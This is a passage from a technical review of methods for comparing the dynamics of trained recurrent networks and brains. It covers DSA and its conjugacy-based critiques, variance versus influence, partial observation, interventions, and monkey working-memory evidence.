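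Comparing networks that run in continuous time also requires deciding whether their timing must match. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) distinguishes conjugacy, which requires corresponding trajectories to have the same timing, from topological equivalence, which doesn't. Two limit cycles at 8 and 12 Hz can be topologically equivalent but not conjugate, which matters if the networks have to produce a rhythm.

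### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Testing for conjugacy directly is hard because there are infinitely many possible relabellings. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), replaces each nonlinear system with a linear one and compares the matrices of the two linear systems.

This is possible because a nonlinear rule can become linear when one tracks more quantities. Take the system

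x₁ → 0.5 x₁
x₂ → 0.8 x₂ + x₁²

The x₁² term makes the update x₂ → 0.8 x₂ + x₁² nonlinear. But if one also tracks s = x₁², then s → 0.25 s and x₂ → 0.8 x₂ + s, so x₁, x₂ and s together follow a linear rule. Koopman operator theory shows that every dynamical system has an exact linear description like this, although it usually needs infinitely many quantities, each a function of the state. The Koopman operator is the linear rule for how all such functions change over one step.

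DSA approximates this operator from recorded activity. Like LOOPER, it starts with delay embedding, which here supplies the extra quantities. It reduces the long list to r coordinates, rescales them to equal variance, and finds the matrix A that best predicts the next step:

v(t+1) ≈ A v(t)

Here v(t) holds the r coordinates at time t. The distance between two networks is then

d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

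where C again ranges over rotations and reflections. C appears on both sides because a change of coordinates affects both the state that the matrix acts on and the state it produces. If one network keeps 90 per cent of its activity along the first axis and 50 per cent along the second, and the other does the reverse, swapping the axes brings the distance to zero. Ostrow and colleagues often report the result as an angle between 0 and π instead.

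Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks of 50 units that had learned the 3-bit flip-flop. Procrustes distances separated the networks by design and activation function, whereas DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier could hardly use them to identify a network's design. Ostrow and colleagues consider this result correct because it agrees with the 2019 survey by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. But that survey excluded networks with unusual numbers of fixed points, so the low distances could also mean that DSA fails to detect saddles that trajectories seldom approach.

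A test with known answers is more convincing. Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 noisy systems of each of three types: two stable fixed points, a line attractor, and a single stable fixed point. They chose the inputs so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. A classifier using DSA distances identified the types almost perfectly, while one using Procrustes distances did not. The noise makes this possible because each type of system responds differently to random displacements. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) tests a harder case in which three such systems also have identical noise correlations. The distance it proposes still separates them because it accounts for how noise at different times is related. The paper also cautions that DSA's delay needs tuning.

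DSA behaved as a measure of conjugacy should in two further tests by Ostrow and colleagues. In the first, they bent a ring attractor without breaking it, and the DSA distance from the original stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. In the second, they removed units to open the ring into a line, then gradually closed the gap. The distance from the line stayed near zero until the ring was almost complete, then jumped nearly to π/2.

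### What small and large distances establish

In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue that such tests don't justify the general conclusion. Two networks can have a small DSA distance without being conjugate, or a large one despite being conjugate, because DSA searches over the wrong set of transformations.

If two systems are conjugate, the relabelling h determines how measurements on one correspond to measurements on the other. Many rotations of the measurements don't come from any relabelling. For example, a rotation can exchange a constant measurement with one that varies with x, but relabelling the states always leaves a constant measurement constant. DSA may therefore align two matrices in a way that no relabelling could produce.

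Godara and colleagues prove that two systems can have Koopman operators that match exactly under a generalised rotation and still differ in their dynamics. In their example, each system's state is a sequence of symbols, endless in both directions, that shifts by one place at each step. One system uses two symbols and the other uses three. Their Koopman operators match because, in both systems, each step turns every measurement of a pattern of symbols into the measurement of the same pattern one place along. But 8 sequences return to themselves after three steps in the two-symbol system, compared with 27 in the three-symbol system. Relabelling one system's states as the other's would require pairing these sequences one to one, which is impossible.

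The opposite error arises because many genuine relabellings aren't rotations. Compare these linear systems:

A = [0.9, 0; 0, 0.5]
B = [0.9, 1; 0, 0.5]

The relabelling h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 2.5x₂, x₂) turns A's dynamics into B's exactly, so the two systems are conjugate. Yet the smallest distance between their matrices over all rotations and reflections is 0.85. Changing the 0.9 in A to 1 produces a system that is only 0.1 from A by the same measure, although it isn't conjugate to A because it has a line attractor and A doesn't.

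The original DSA's rescaling to equal variance would remove the discrepancy between A and B, provided the two recordings covered corresponding states. It generally wouldn't remove one caused by a curved relabelling. Ostrow and colleagues had already suggested letting C be any invertible matrix if one only wants to identify conjugacy. That would help with cases like B, but it would also allow even more transformations that don't correspond to a relabelling.

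### Searching over relabellings

Godara and colleagues propose Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), which starts from a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. For each candidate, it computes the matrix P_θ that best converts measurements on the first system into measurements on the second. With F and G now standing for the two fitted Koopman matrices, the distance is

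d = min ‖P_θ F − G P_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖

over all θ. In the example above, the P for the correct relabelling has rows (1, −2.5) and (0, 1), and it gives a distance of exactly zero between A and B.

The main tests use the logistic map, f(x) = kx(1 − x), on numbers between 0 and 1. At k = 2 the state settles at 0.5, and at k = 4 it is chaotic. Godara and colleagues took ten values of k from 2 to 4 and relabelled each system with

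h_θ(x) = x + θ sin(πx)

With θ = 0.1, the fixed point for k = 2 moves from 0.5 to 0.6, but the dynamics are otherwise the same. A measure of conjugacy should therefore give the same pattern of distances among the ten systems even if one system in each pair is relabeled. As θ rose to 0.3, the correlation between the patterns with and without relabeling fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for CSA, which also recovered the value of θ.

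They then kept the systems unchanged and described one side with sine waves and the other with polynomials. The correlation was 0.98 for CSA and 0.67 for DSA. They also relabelled simple contracting systems in a test with delay embedding, which is closer to how researchers use DSA. The CSA distance between each system and its relabelled copy never exceeded about 0.08, whereas the DSA distance rose to between 0.5 and 0.8, even after they scaled it down for matrix size.

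These results show that DSA can treat conjugate systems as different, but not how often it does so for trained networks. The test systems are one-dimensional, and the delay-embedding pipeline, as Godara and colleagues describe it, omits the rescaling to equal variance, which may explain part of the gap. CSA had a large advantage because its family of candidates always contained the right relabelling. Godara and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to isolate the mathematical issue. In the delay-embedding test, CSA also used the systems' equations. For a network of 100 units, nobody knows the right family in advance, and if the chosen family is too narrow, CSA will miss real conjugacies.

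*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) introduces DFORM, which avoids choosing a small family of relabellings by training a neural network to find one. DFORM needs the equations of both systems, which give the velocity at every state. It moves each velocity arrow of the first system through the relabelling and compares its direction with that of the second system's arrow at the corresponding state. The score is the average cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows always point the same way. By default DFORM ignores speed, so it tests for a smooth form of equivalence rather than conjugacy. If the score is high, one can inspect the relabelling that produced it. A low score may mean that the systems differ or that training missed a relabelling that exists.

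### Inputs and computing time

DSA fits a rule that predicts activity from past activity alone, so a property of the input can appear in the fit as a property of the network. For example, a unit might halve its activity at each step and add an input. If the input is independent noise, predicting the next value from the present one gives a factor of 0.5. If the input keeps 90 per cent of its value from step to step, the factor is 0.97, which implies a memory time of 28 steps instead of 1.4. A fit that also uses the value from one step earlier recovers both rates, 0.5 and 0.9, but does not show which one belongs to the network.

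Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, fit a separate matrix for the input:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

They then list the effects of an input pulse on each network after successive steps, K = (B, AB, A²B, …), and find the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two lists. With this alignment, they can compare the A matrices and the B matrices separately.

InputDSA was tested on random networks of 20 units, only two of which were recorded. The networks covered all four combinations of two versions of A and two of B. Grouping was measured with the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separated. In a sample run, InputDSA scored 0.94 for grouping the networks by A, compared with 0.6 for DSA. For grouping by B, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.19 for a simpler fit that did not account for the unrecorded units.

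InputDSA assumes that inputs add to the activity. But the context signal in Mante and colleagues' network changes how the network responds to other inputs, which a single pair of matrices may not capture. The analyst also has to decide what counts as input. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) includes the agent's previous action and reward as well as its current observation.

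Computing time is a practical obstacle for large surveys. A survey of 240 networks has 28,680 pairs to compare. Ostrow and colleagues needed at least 30 seconds per pair, so the survey would take at least ten days or so on one processor. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses the number of coordinates automatically and searches for the best rotation more efficiently. It was about 15 times faster on the ring and line tests and gave similar results. At that speed, the same survey would take about 16 hours.

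But it has the same objective as DSA, so the objections of Godara and colleagues still apply. Behrad and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method can separate two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, which a faster measure based on eigenvalues alone struggled to do. The linear systems A and B above also have the same eigenvalues and different eigenvectors, yet they are conjugate. This sensitivity is a strength only if one wants to detect any difference in the flow, rather than only differences that remain after relabelling.

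### Distances and errors on new stimuli

An exact match between two networks that includes their inputs and outputs would guarantee that they make the same errors. If their states correspond at the start of a trial and both receive the same inputs, their states correspond at every later step. They therefore give the same answer to every sequence, including combinations they weren't trained on.

A match that leaves out the inputs guarantees much less. Suppose two networks are trained on the original vibration pairs, and one merges 20 with 40 while the other merges 10 with 40. Suppose also that each stores its two remaining alternatives at two stable fixed points with a saddle between them. Their dynamics during the delay could be conjugate, and DSA could give a distance of zero. But the first network should answer (40, 15) correctly and the second incorrectly. No relabelling can match the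 inputs as well, because 20 and 40 lead to the same state in the first network and to different states in the second.

A large distance is no better as evidence that two networks will make different errors. Both could use the same lookup table and fail on the same pairs, even if one stores its memories at fixed points and the other on limit cycles.

Distances between these extremes are even harder to interpret. A fitted matrix averages over all the recorded states, while an error on a new stimulus may depend on a few states near a boundary between memories. In their study of solution degeneracy, Huang and colleagues also note that the size of a DSA distance depends on the settings, so they kept the settings constant within each task and used distances between recordings of the same network as a baseline. When they used canonical correlation instead, the factors that had made networks' dynamics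 more alike didn't have the same effects.

Distances between networks can still be related to performance. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues used InputDSA to compare 15 networks trained to find the source of a simulated odour. Inputs affected the dynamics of the five best networks in similar ways, and differently from those of the five that never succeeded. The dynamics without input did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the researchers had chosen the groups by performance before comparing them, and the result doesn't show which odour plumes a given network would fail to follow.

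For untrained combinations, a distance might be most useful for deciding which networks to test. One could group many trained networks by an input-aware distance, test one network from each group on every new pair, and predict that the others in its group will make the same errors. Testing the rest would show how often that prediction holds.

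## When does the observed activity mislead about the algorithm?

An accurate description of a network's activity can still support a wrong claim about its algorithm. The largest patterns of activity may not drive the output. The recording may leave out units that matter, and during the recorded trials the network may never enter the part of state space that determines its answer to a new stimulus. The usual remedy is to change the hidden state or the weights and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

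### Variance and influence

Many analyses keep only the few directions in state space along which activity varies most. The recall task of Qian and Pehlevan shows how this can discard the mechanism. A linear network receives a brief pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ:

dx/dt = −x + W x + b u(t)
y = c · x

Here u is the input, b holds its weights, and c holds the readout weights. The output is free at all other times. To see which of the many possible solutions different constraints favour, Qian and Pehlevan considered only networks that recall z exactly and minimised

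activity cost + λ × weight cost

The activity penalty is the squared length of the hidden state, summed over time. The weight penalty is the sum of the squared recurrent and input weights.

When λ is large, the best network has a rank-1 weight matrix, so W acts along a single direction. The network receives the stimulus, holds it and produces the output along that direction. For delays longer than one time constant, activity along it hardly decays, as on a line attractor. Ordinary training from small weights finds this simple solution if it keeps the weights stable.

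When λ is small, the best networks resemble a chain. The stimulus passes through a series of directions and grows along the way, so activity stays low during the delay and peaks near the readout. A persistent memory of a stimulus of size 1 requires activity of at least 1 throughout the delay, so its activity penalty is at least τ. If large weights are not penalized, a chain of N directions can reduce the activity penalty to about πτ/N, or 6 per cent of τ for a chain of 50.

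To measure influence, suppose someone pushes the state by a small amount ε along a direction v at time t. The output at time τ then changes by

Δy = ε v · q(τ − t), where q(s) = exp(Aᵀs) c and A = W − I

Each entry of q(s) is the effect of pushing one unit when a time s remains before the readout. In a chain of two units, let

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10 x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

The output is x₁, the delay is 1, and the stimulus enters only unit 2, with an input weight of 0.272 so that the final output is correct. With time s remaining, the units' influence on the final output is q(s) = (e^(−s), 10 s e^(−s)). Halfway through the delay, after a stimulus of 1, the activity is 0.82 in unit 1 and 0.16 in unit 2, and unit 1 accounts for 96 per cent of the variance across stimuli. But q is (0.61, 3.03), so a push to unit 2 changes the output five times as much as an equal push to unit 1. Multiplying each unit's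 activity by its influence gives 0.5 for both, so unit 2 contributes half of the final output despite having only 4 per cent of the variance.

Qian and Pehlevan found the same dissociation in larger networks optimised for low activity. As λ fell, the rank of the weight matrix grew, but the activity still occupied only a few dimensions. A plot of the leading components would therefore make a long chain look like a much simpler system. Demixed PCA failed in the opposite way on the vibration network, where a visible difference had no effect on the answer.

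Low activity makes a network more sensitive to noise. The products of activity and influence must add up to 1 at every moment of the delay, as 0.5 and 0.5 do in the example, so smaller activity requires greater influence per unit of activity. Over time this gives

E_x E_q ≥ τ²

where E_x is the activity cost for a stimulus of size 1 and E_q is the same sum computed for q. When Qian and Pehlevan also penalised E_q, activity in the less visible directions was no longer negligible, and the dimension of the activity grew with the rank of the weights. A network that has to withstand noise may therefore be easier to understand from its activity.

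The dissociation also appeared in nonlinear networks of 128 units that had to remember "left" or "right" through a delay. Qian and Pehlevan identified the directions that encoded the cue, the choice and the response, then pushed the state along other directions. Some of these pushes flipped the choice, and did so more often when training had penalised activity more heavily relative to weights. This is a reason for caution with networks like those of Kay and colleagues, who also penalised high activity during training but didn't test for this effect.

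### Unrecorded units

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) built two networks that keep a running total of an input, one a line attractor and the other a chain. They recorded 5 per cent of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained a line attractor, although only one of the networks did.

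A common criterion for a line attractor is log₂(τ₁/τ₂) > 1, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants of the fitted model. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest direction decayed more than 64 times more slowly than the next. For the chain, this slow direction was an artefact. A five-dimensional chain can hold a memory for only about five time constants of a single unit, so a five-dimensional model can reproduce a longer memory only by making one direction decay very slowly.

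A smaller version of the problem can be solved exactly. Suppose 100 units form a chain in which each excites the next with weight 1 and all receive independent noise. An analyst records only the last unit and fits

dx/dt = −x + a x + noise

Qian and colleagues' formula for unlimited data gives a = 0.91, which implies a time constant of 11.3. With 10,000 units in the chain, the time constant would be 113. Yet no unit in either chain excites itself, and each has a time constant of 1. The recorded unit fluctuates slowly because it receives noise that has passed through all the others, but in the model this slowness comes from the unit itself.

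Some mechanisms don't cause this error. Qian and colleagues proved that if the recurrent weights are symmetric, as in a classic line attractor, the fitted time constants can't exceed the longest real one. The fitted model still recovers a true line attractor when only a small fraction of the units are recorded. The model is therefore correct if the real network is a line attractor but wrong if it is the chain, and its accuracy on the recorded units doesn't show which network produced the activity.

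In nonlinear networks, the fitted models also contained limit cycles and stable fixed points that the original networks lacked. Spurious limit cycles appeared with four different fitting methods, and adding hidden units to the models did not fix the problem. Delay embedding, which LOOPER and DSA use to compensate for missing variables, did not appear to distinguish the two integrators either. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that a very sparse sample of neurons can give a very inaccurate reconstruction even when the analyst knows the equations.

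An analyst can record every unit of a trained network, but discarding the directions with little variance can cause the same problem as recording only some of the units. Researchers often choose the smallest model that explains most of the variance. Qian and colleagues found that this rule would select at most two dimensions for the two integrators.

Fitted models can also reproduce the observed activity through the wrong mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish brain, in which one population of neurons depends on input from another. An unconstrained model largely missed this input and relied on recurrent dynamics within the receiving population. When the researchers started it from an extreme state, it oscillated and decayed at the wrong rate. A model given the possible connections, but not their strengths, recovered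 the right mechanism. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) argues that when models of single neurons are trained on current and voltage, recovering the hidden states does not guarantee that the model has the right mechanism.

### Regions that no trial visits

Suppose a system follows dx/dt = x − x³, with stable fixed points at −1 and 1 and a boundary between them at 0. If every recorded trial stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the state always moves toward 1. A model whose only attractor is at 1 could match the system exactly over that range. After a push to −0.2, the real system would move to −1, but the model would return to 1.

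Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, studied this problem for models learned from recorded trajectories. They measured error partly as the share of starting states from which the model's long-term behaviour differs in kind or location from the system's. If a model is perfect in a basin that fills 70 per cent of the region of interest but misses the attractor in the rest, the error is 0.3. They proved that the error from a missed attractor is proportional to the volume of its basin, and that flexible models without suitable built-in assumptions generally can't learn about basins absent from their data, even with more recordings from the basins already sampled. Success on a chaotic system with only one attractor doesn't show that a model can generalise to unseen basins, since one long trajectory can be enough to reveal that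 system's dynamics.

An analyst can simulate a trained network from any starting state, because its equations are known, but there are far too many states to try. Ten values for each of 100 units would give 10¹⁰⁰ starting states. Standard fixed-point searches therefore start near trained trajectories, and LOOPER uses only recorded states. Untrained pairs such as (10, 30), for which the vibration network's scaffold gave no prediction, may drive the network into states that no training trial reached.

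The function ψ that Dabholkar and Barak use to locate the boundary between two attractors grows exponentially as the state moves:

ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0)) e^(λt), with λ > 0

For the one-dimensional system above with λ = 1, one solution is ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|, which is zero at the boundary. In larger systems, the function can wrongly become zero across a whole basin or capture only one of several boundaries. To prevent this, Dabholkar and Barak add a penalty and train several functions on states sampled near the boundary. They find those states by searching between known attractors, so the method won't reveal unsuspected ones.

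*Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* models families of systems that differ in a parameter, such as a reaction rate. Its models assume that the parameter affects only a few interactions, and that it can move a fixed point without changing the dynamics around it. These assumptions helped the models predict new types of behaviour at parameter values outside the range of their training data. The assumptions suit many physical systems but may not suit a trained recurrent network, in which one input can affect many units at once.

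### Changing the hidden state

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information an analyst has found. For example, the analyst can add a vector to the hidden state mid-trial, or swap all or part of the state between two trials.

In the two-unit chain, take one trial with a stimulus of 1 and another with −1. Swapping unit 1's activity between the trials halfway through the delay makes both outputs 0, because unit 2 still supplies half of the original answer. Swapping both units' activity exchanges the outputs. Unit 1 therefore does not hold the memory alone, even though it has 96 per cent of the variance.

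One could apply the same test to the vibration network that merged 20 with 40. At the end of the delay, swapping the states after 20 and 40 should leave the answers unchanged, while swapping the states after 10 and 20 should reverse them when F2 is 15.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) intervened on a much larger recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The network learned by reinforcement, without an explicit model of the game. It has three LSTM layers, each with 32 cell-state values for every square of the grid, and updates them three times before each move.

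Bush and colleagues proposed that the network stores a plan by recording, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They trained linear probes to predict these directions from the cell state's 32 values at a square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the cell state contains this information.

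For the causal test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short route, which the network normally takes. Each probe has a vector w for every possible prediction, including "never", and adding w to the cell state raises the probe's score for that prediction. They added the "never" vector along the short route at every step, and the appropriate direction vector at the start of the long route until the network acted on it. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

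| Layer | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly did better than random vectors of similar size. But random vectors often worked too, and their success rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points across the five sets, so a few successful examples would have been poor evidence. The layer 3 results are the most convincing, since the gap between probe and random vectors is largest there for both routes.

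These interventions show that the stored plan influences behaviour, but they provide less evidence about how the network forms the plan. Bush and colleagues suggest that it searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, mainly because the decoded plans grow that way in examples. More direct evidence comes from the weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban network and found connections that extend plans in both directions. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can emerge.

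### Removing connections

Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, intervened on the weights instead. A Schur decomposition rotates the state space so that the weight matrix has blocks on the diagonal, which contain its eigenvalues, and one-way couplings above them. The two-unit chain already has this form. Both eigenvalues of its W are zero, and removing the coupling of 10 leaves them unchanged but stops the stimulus from reaching the output.

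Dräger divided the blocks into a leading group, which had the largest eigenvalues, and a remaining group, then removed different sets of couplings without retraining. The first network tested had 72 units and had to store eight symbols and keep replaying them. Removing the couplings within the remaining group left its accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing those from the remaining group to the leading group reduced it to 64 per cent, with chance at 50. A second network, trained with a different construction of the weight matrix, also solved the task. It had almost no couplings from the remaining group to the leading group, and removing them made no difference.

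The couplings that were dispensable in the first network were essential on other tasks. The table shows averages over three 64-unit networks per task. Error is the fraction of the target's variance that the output fails to explain, so a network that always output the target's mean would have an error of 1.

| Task | Error before removal | Increase after removing couplings within the rest | Increase after removing couplings from the rest to the leading group |
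|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3-bit flip-flop | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Sine wave | 0.004 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

When removing a coupling does no harm, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. Dräger notes that these simple tasks may use only a few directions in state space, and the removal may be harmless because it doesn't affect those directions. The coupling could still matter for inputs outside the test set.

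### What interventions leave open

Ablation can miss a redundant mechanism. Suppose a network stores the same bit, as +1 or −1, in each of two units and answers with the sign of their sum. Silencing either unit alone leaves the answer unchanged, so an analyst who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither holds the memory, even though silencing both destroys it.

An intervention can also produce a state that the network would never reach by itself. In the one-dimensional example, a push to −0.2 reveals a real attractor at −1, but that attractor plays no part in the recorded trials. Swapping complete states between trials mostly avoids this problem, because each state occurred in a real trial. Swapping the activity of only some units can create a state that never occurs in a real trial.

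In brains, researchers can neither set every neuron's activity nor record all the effects. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (2023) inferred a line attractor from a model fitted to mouse recordings and acknowledged that a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues have since reported causal evidence from mice in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024). Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely a perturbation must target neurons to distinguish a line attractor from a chain. Electrical stimulation can also saturate the electrodes that deliver it. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) excludes data from the saturated electrodes and proves that, under certain conditions, the remaining data can still determine the hidden states up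 to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift).

It also matters when the effect of a push is measured, because rival algorithms may predict nearly the same result at one moment and very different results later. In the chain of 100 units, a push to the last unit decays with a time constant of 1, but the fitted model predicts 11.3. After 0.1 time units, 90 per cent of the push remains and the model predicts 99 per cent, a difference that noise could easily obscure. After three time units, 5 per cent remains and the model predicts 77 per cent.

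## Do brains and trained networks with equal accuracy use the same algorithm?

Neuroscientists often train a network on an animal's task, hoping it will solve the task the way the animal does. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that it does, since even networks with the same design and training set can learn different algorithms. Brennan and colleagues therefore compared dynamics. They applied LOOPER to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing the vibration task, then compared the resulting scaffold with those of their trained networks.

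Brennan and Proekt kept the six stimulus pairs with the most trials across hundreds of recording sessions, and the 179 neurons with at least ten trials for each pair. The monkeys' scaffold matches that of the network trained on the repaired stimuli, with three trajectories after F1 and six after F2. The network trained on pairs like the monkeys' own has a different scaffold, in which two values of F1 merge during the delay.

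To validate the monkeys' scaffold, Brennan and colleagues built it from some of the data and matched the rest to it. The held-out activity fell on the expected trajectory at 96 per cent of 3,960 time points. While the monkeys had to classify and remember F1, agreement averaged 99 per cent and never fell below 98. After F2, it averaged 98 per cent. These figures are far above what random assignment to trajectories would give, but activity from neurons that respond to the stimuli would easily exceed that baseline. The results show that the scaffold is reproducible in this dataset, but not that it describes the monkeys' algorithm.

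The activity looked quite different in the two systems. Three principal components captured 83 per cent of the variance in the network but 56 per cent in the monkeys. Even the best-matching directions, found by canonical correlation analysis, accounted for only 51 per cent of the network's variance and 25 per cent of the monkeys'. Brennan and colleagues conclude that the systems share a computation but carry it out with different patterns of activity.

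However, a shared scaffold is a fairly coarse match. Some of Turner and colleagues' delayed discrimination networks stored the first stimulus (F1) at slow points, and others stored it on limit cycles. Either kind could produce three separate trajectories during the delay. The match shows that the monkeys' neurons and the network both keep three values of F1 apart, but they may use different mechanisms to do so.

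### Did the monkeys learn the general rule?

Brennan and colleagues go further and say that the monkeys learned the more general algorithm, while the network trained on similar stimuli exploited the statistics of those stimuli. They base this on the scaffold, not on the monkeys' answers to new pairs such as (40, 25). A monkey has to remember F1 to apply the general rule, but it could remember all three values of F1 distinctly and still have memorised six separate answers.

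The splits after F2 don't answer the question either. Each F1 had one lower and one higher F2, and the analysis included only correct trials because the monkeys made errors on only about 5 per cent of trials. Within each of the three branches, each F2 therefore always went with the same answer, so the branch would split in two whether the neurons compared the frequencies or only registered F2. Error trials could separate these possibilities. When a monkey wrongly answers "less" to (20, 25), the trajectory should follow the usual branch for 25 if it represents F2, and the other branch if it represents the answer.

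Another problem with combining neurons from different sessions is that it removes any noise they would share on a single trial. Suppose each neuron's firing differs between two values of F1 by 0.2 standard deviations. If the noise is independent, 179 such neurons separate the values by 2.7 standard deviations, and the best dividing line misclassifies about 9 per cent of trials. If the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of neurons, and all of them respond to F1 in the same direction, the separation falls to 0.6 and the error rises to 38 per cent. The loss in a real brain can't be measured from the artificial trials. It may be much smaller than in this example, since some prefrontal neurons fire more for higher frequencies and others fire less, and subtracting one group from the other cancels noise they share.

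Pooling neurons across monkeys can also hide a merge. The 179 neurons probably come from more than one monkey. If so, one monkey might have kept all three values apart while another merged two of them. The combined population would still show three trajectories, because the first monkey's neurons alone would separate them.

The original experiments provide other evidence. Brody, Hernández and colleagues (2003) describe them in detail and add data from a fifth monkey in *Timing and Neural Encoding of Somatosensory Parametric Working Memory*. They designed one of their two main stimulus sets so that no value of F1 predicted the answer. This prevents a monkey from choosing a button before F2 arrives, but it doesn't control for the network's shortcut, which relies on F2.

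The monkeys' training makes it less plausible that they used the shortcut of judging from F2 alone. Brody and colleagues deliberately used larger differences for the recordings, but they had first trained the monkeys to their perceptual limit, a difference of about 2 to 4 Hz. If, in comparisons that fine, an F2 of 22 Hz sometimes follows an F1 of 20 Hz and sometimes one of 24 Hz, a monkey cannot answer reliably from F2 alone.

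The network had no such practice. Even its frequencies didn't exactly match the monkeys', since Brody and colleagues give the range of F1 as 10 to 34 Hz and the network's highest F1 was 40 Hz. Brennan and colleagues suggest that the monkeys and the network reached different solutions because their learning rules are fundamentally different, but the difference in training could be enough to explain this. A fairer comparison would train a network on the same sequence of stimuli that a monkey received from its first day of training.

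The responses of individual neurons to F1 also suggest that the monkeys do not merge values of F1 as the network does. Brody and colleagues analysed 1,379 neurons and found 557 whose firing during the delay rose or fell steadily with F1. In 126 of these, firing depended on F1 in every second of the delay. A straight line best described the responses of 54 of the 126, and most of the others curved gently. If the monkeys had merged the two higher values of F1, firing should level off above the middle of the range. If they had merged the lowest value with the highest but not with the middle one, firing would have to rise and then fall, or the reverse. Among the records without a steady rise or fall, only 3.5 per cent showed any significant dependence on F1, about as many as chance would produce.

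Neurons can carry information that an animal doesn't use, as the network's leftover difference between 20 and 40 showed. Brody and colleagues addressed this using the monkeys' errors. For each stimulus pair, they compared a neuron's firing between trials that ended in one choice and trials that ended in the other. The result, called choice probability, is 0.5 if the two sets of firing rates overlap completely and 1 if they are completely separate in the expected direction.

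For the 126 persistent neurons, the average was significantly above 0.5 and grew during the delay. When a neuron that prefers high frequencies fired more than usual after an F1 of 22, the monkey was more likely to answer that F1 had been higher. This relationship would be expected if the monkey compares F2 with a noisy memory of F1. It appeared before F2 arrived, so it can't be a trace of the decision, and it is better evidence of a comparison than the scaffold is.

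The choice probabilities don't show conclusively that the monkeys compared the two frequencies, because Brody and colleagues averaged over stimulus pairs. An average of 0.55 could come from 0.6 on half the pairs and 0.5 on the rest, where the monkey may have ignored F1. Separate values for each pair would help, as would a few trials with new combinations of frequencies. The monkeys probably learned to compare the frequencies, but most of the support for this comes from their training and their errors.

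### Three ways to hold the first frequency

The LOOPER analysis can't show whether the monkeys stored F1 as a continuous quantity or as one of three categories, because it included only three values of F1. The smooth responses that Brody and colleagues found suggest a continuous quantity. A line attractor is the obvious mechanism for storing one, but the state on a line attractor stays still, so each neuron's firing should be constant during the delay.

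Firing changed significantly over the delay in 560 of 777 neurons (72 per cent), and in 113 of the 126 persistent ones. When Brody and colleagues ignored the first and last half-second, firing still changed in 84 of the 126.

This alone doesn't rule out a line attractor, because the state could move in directions unrelated to the memory. Suppose

h(t) = a(t) + F1 · v

where a(t) is a path that is the same on every trial and v is a fixed direction. Every neuron's firing can change over time while the memory stays put along v. But in this case the effect of F1 on each neuron would be constant. In the first four monkeys, Brody and colleagues classified 345 neurons with F1-dependent firing. They found 121 in which the effect of F1 was present early in the delay and gone by the end, 101 in which it appeared only late, and 90 in which it lasted throughout. The direction v must therefore change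 during the delay too.

Some of this change seems to depend on how long a delay the monkey expects. Brody and colleagues recorded a few neurons first in blocks of trials with a 3-second delay and then in blocks with a 6-second delay. In the seven late neurons they examined, the response during the 6-second delay looked like the 3-second response stretched by a factor of about two. The monkeys were right on 79 per cent of the first trials of a 6-second block, compared with 95 per cent of the second trials and 93 per cent of later ones. The drop on the first trial suggests that the memory, or the way the monkey reads it, is timed for the expected delay, because memories drifting along a line would by itself impair every 6-second trial. Surprise might also have distracted the animals on the first trial.

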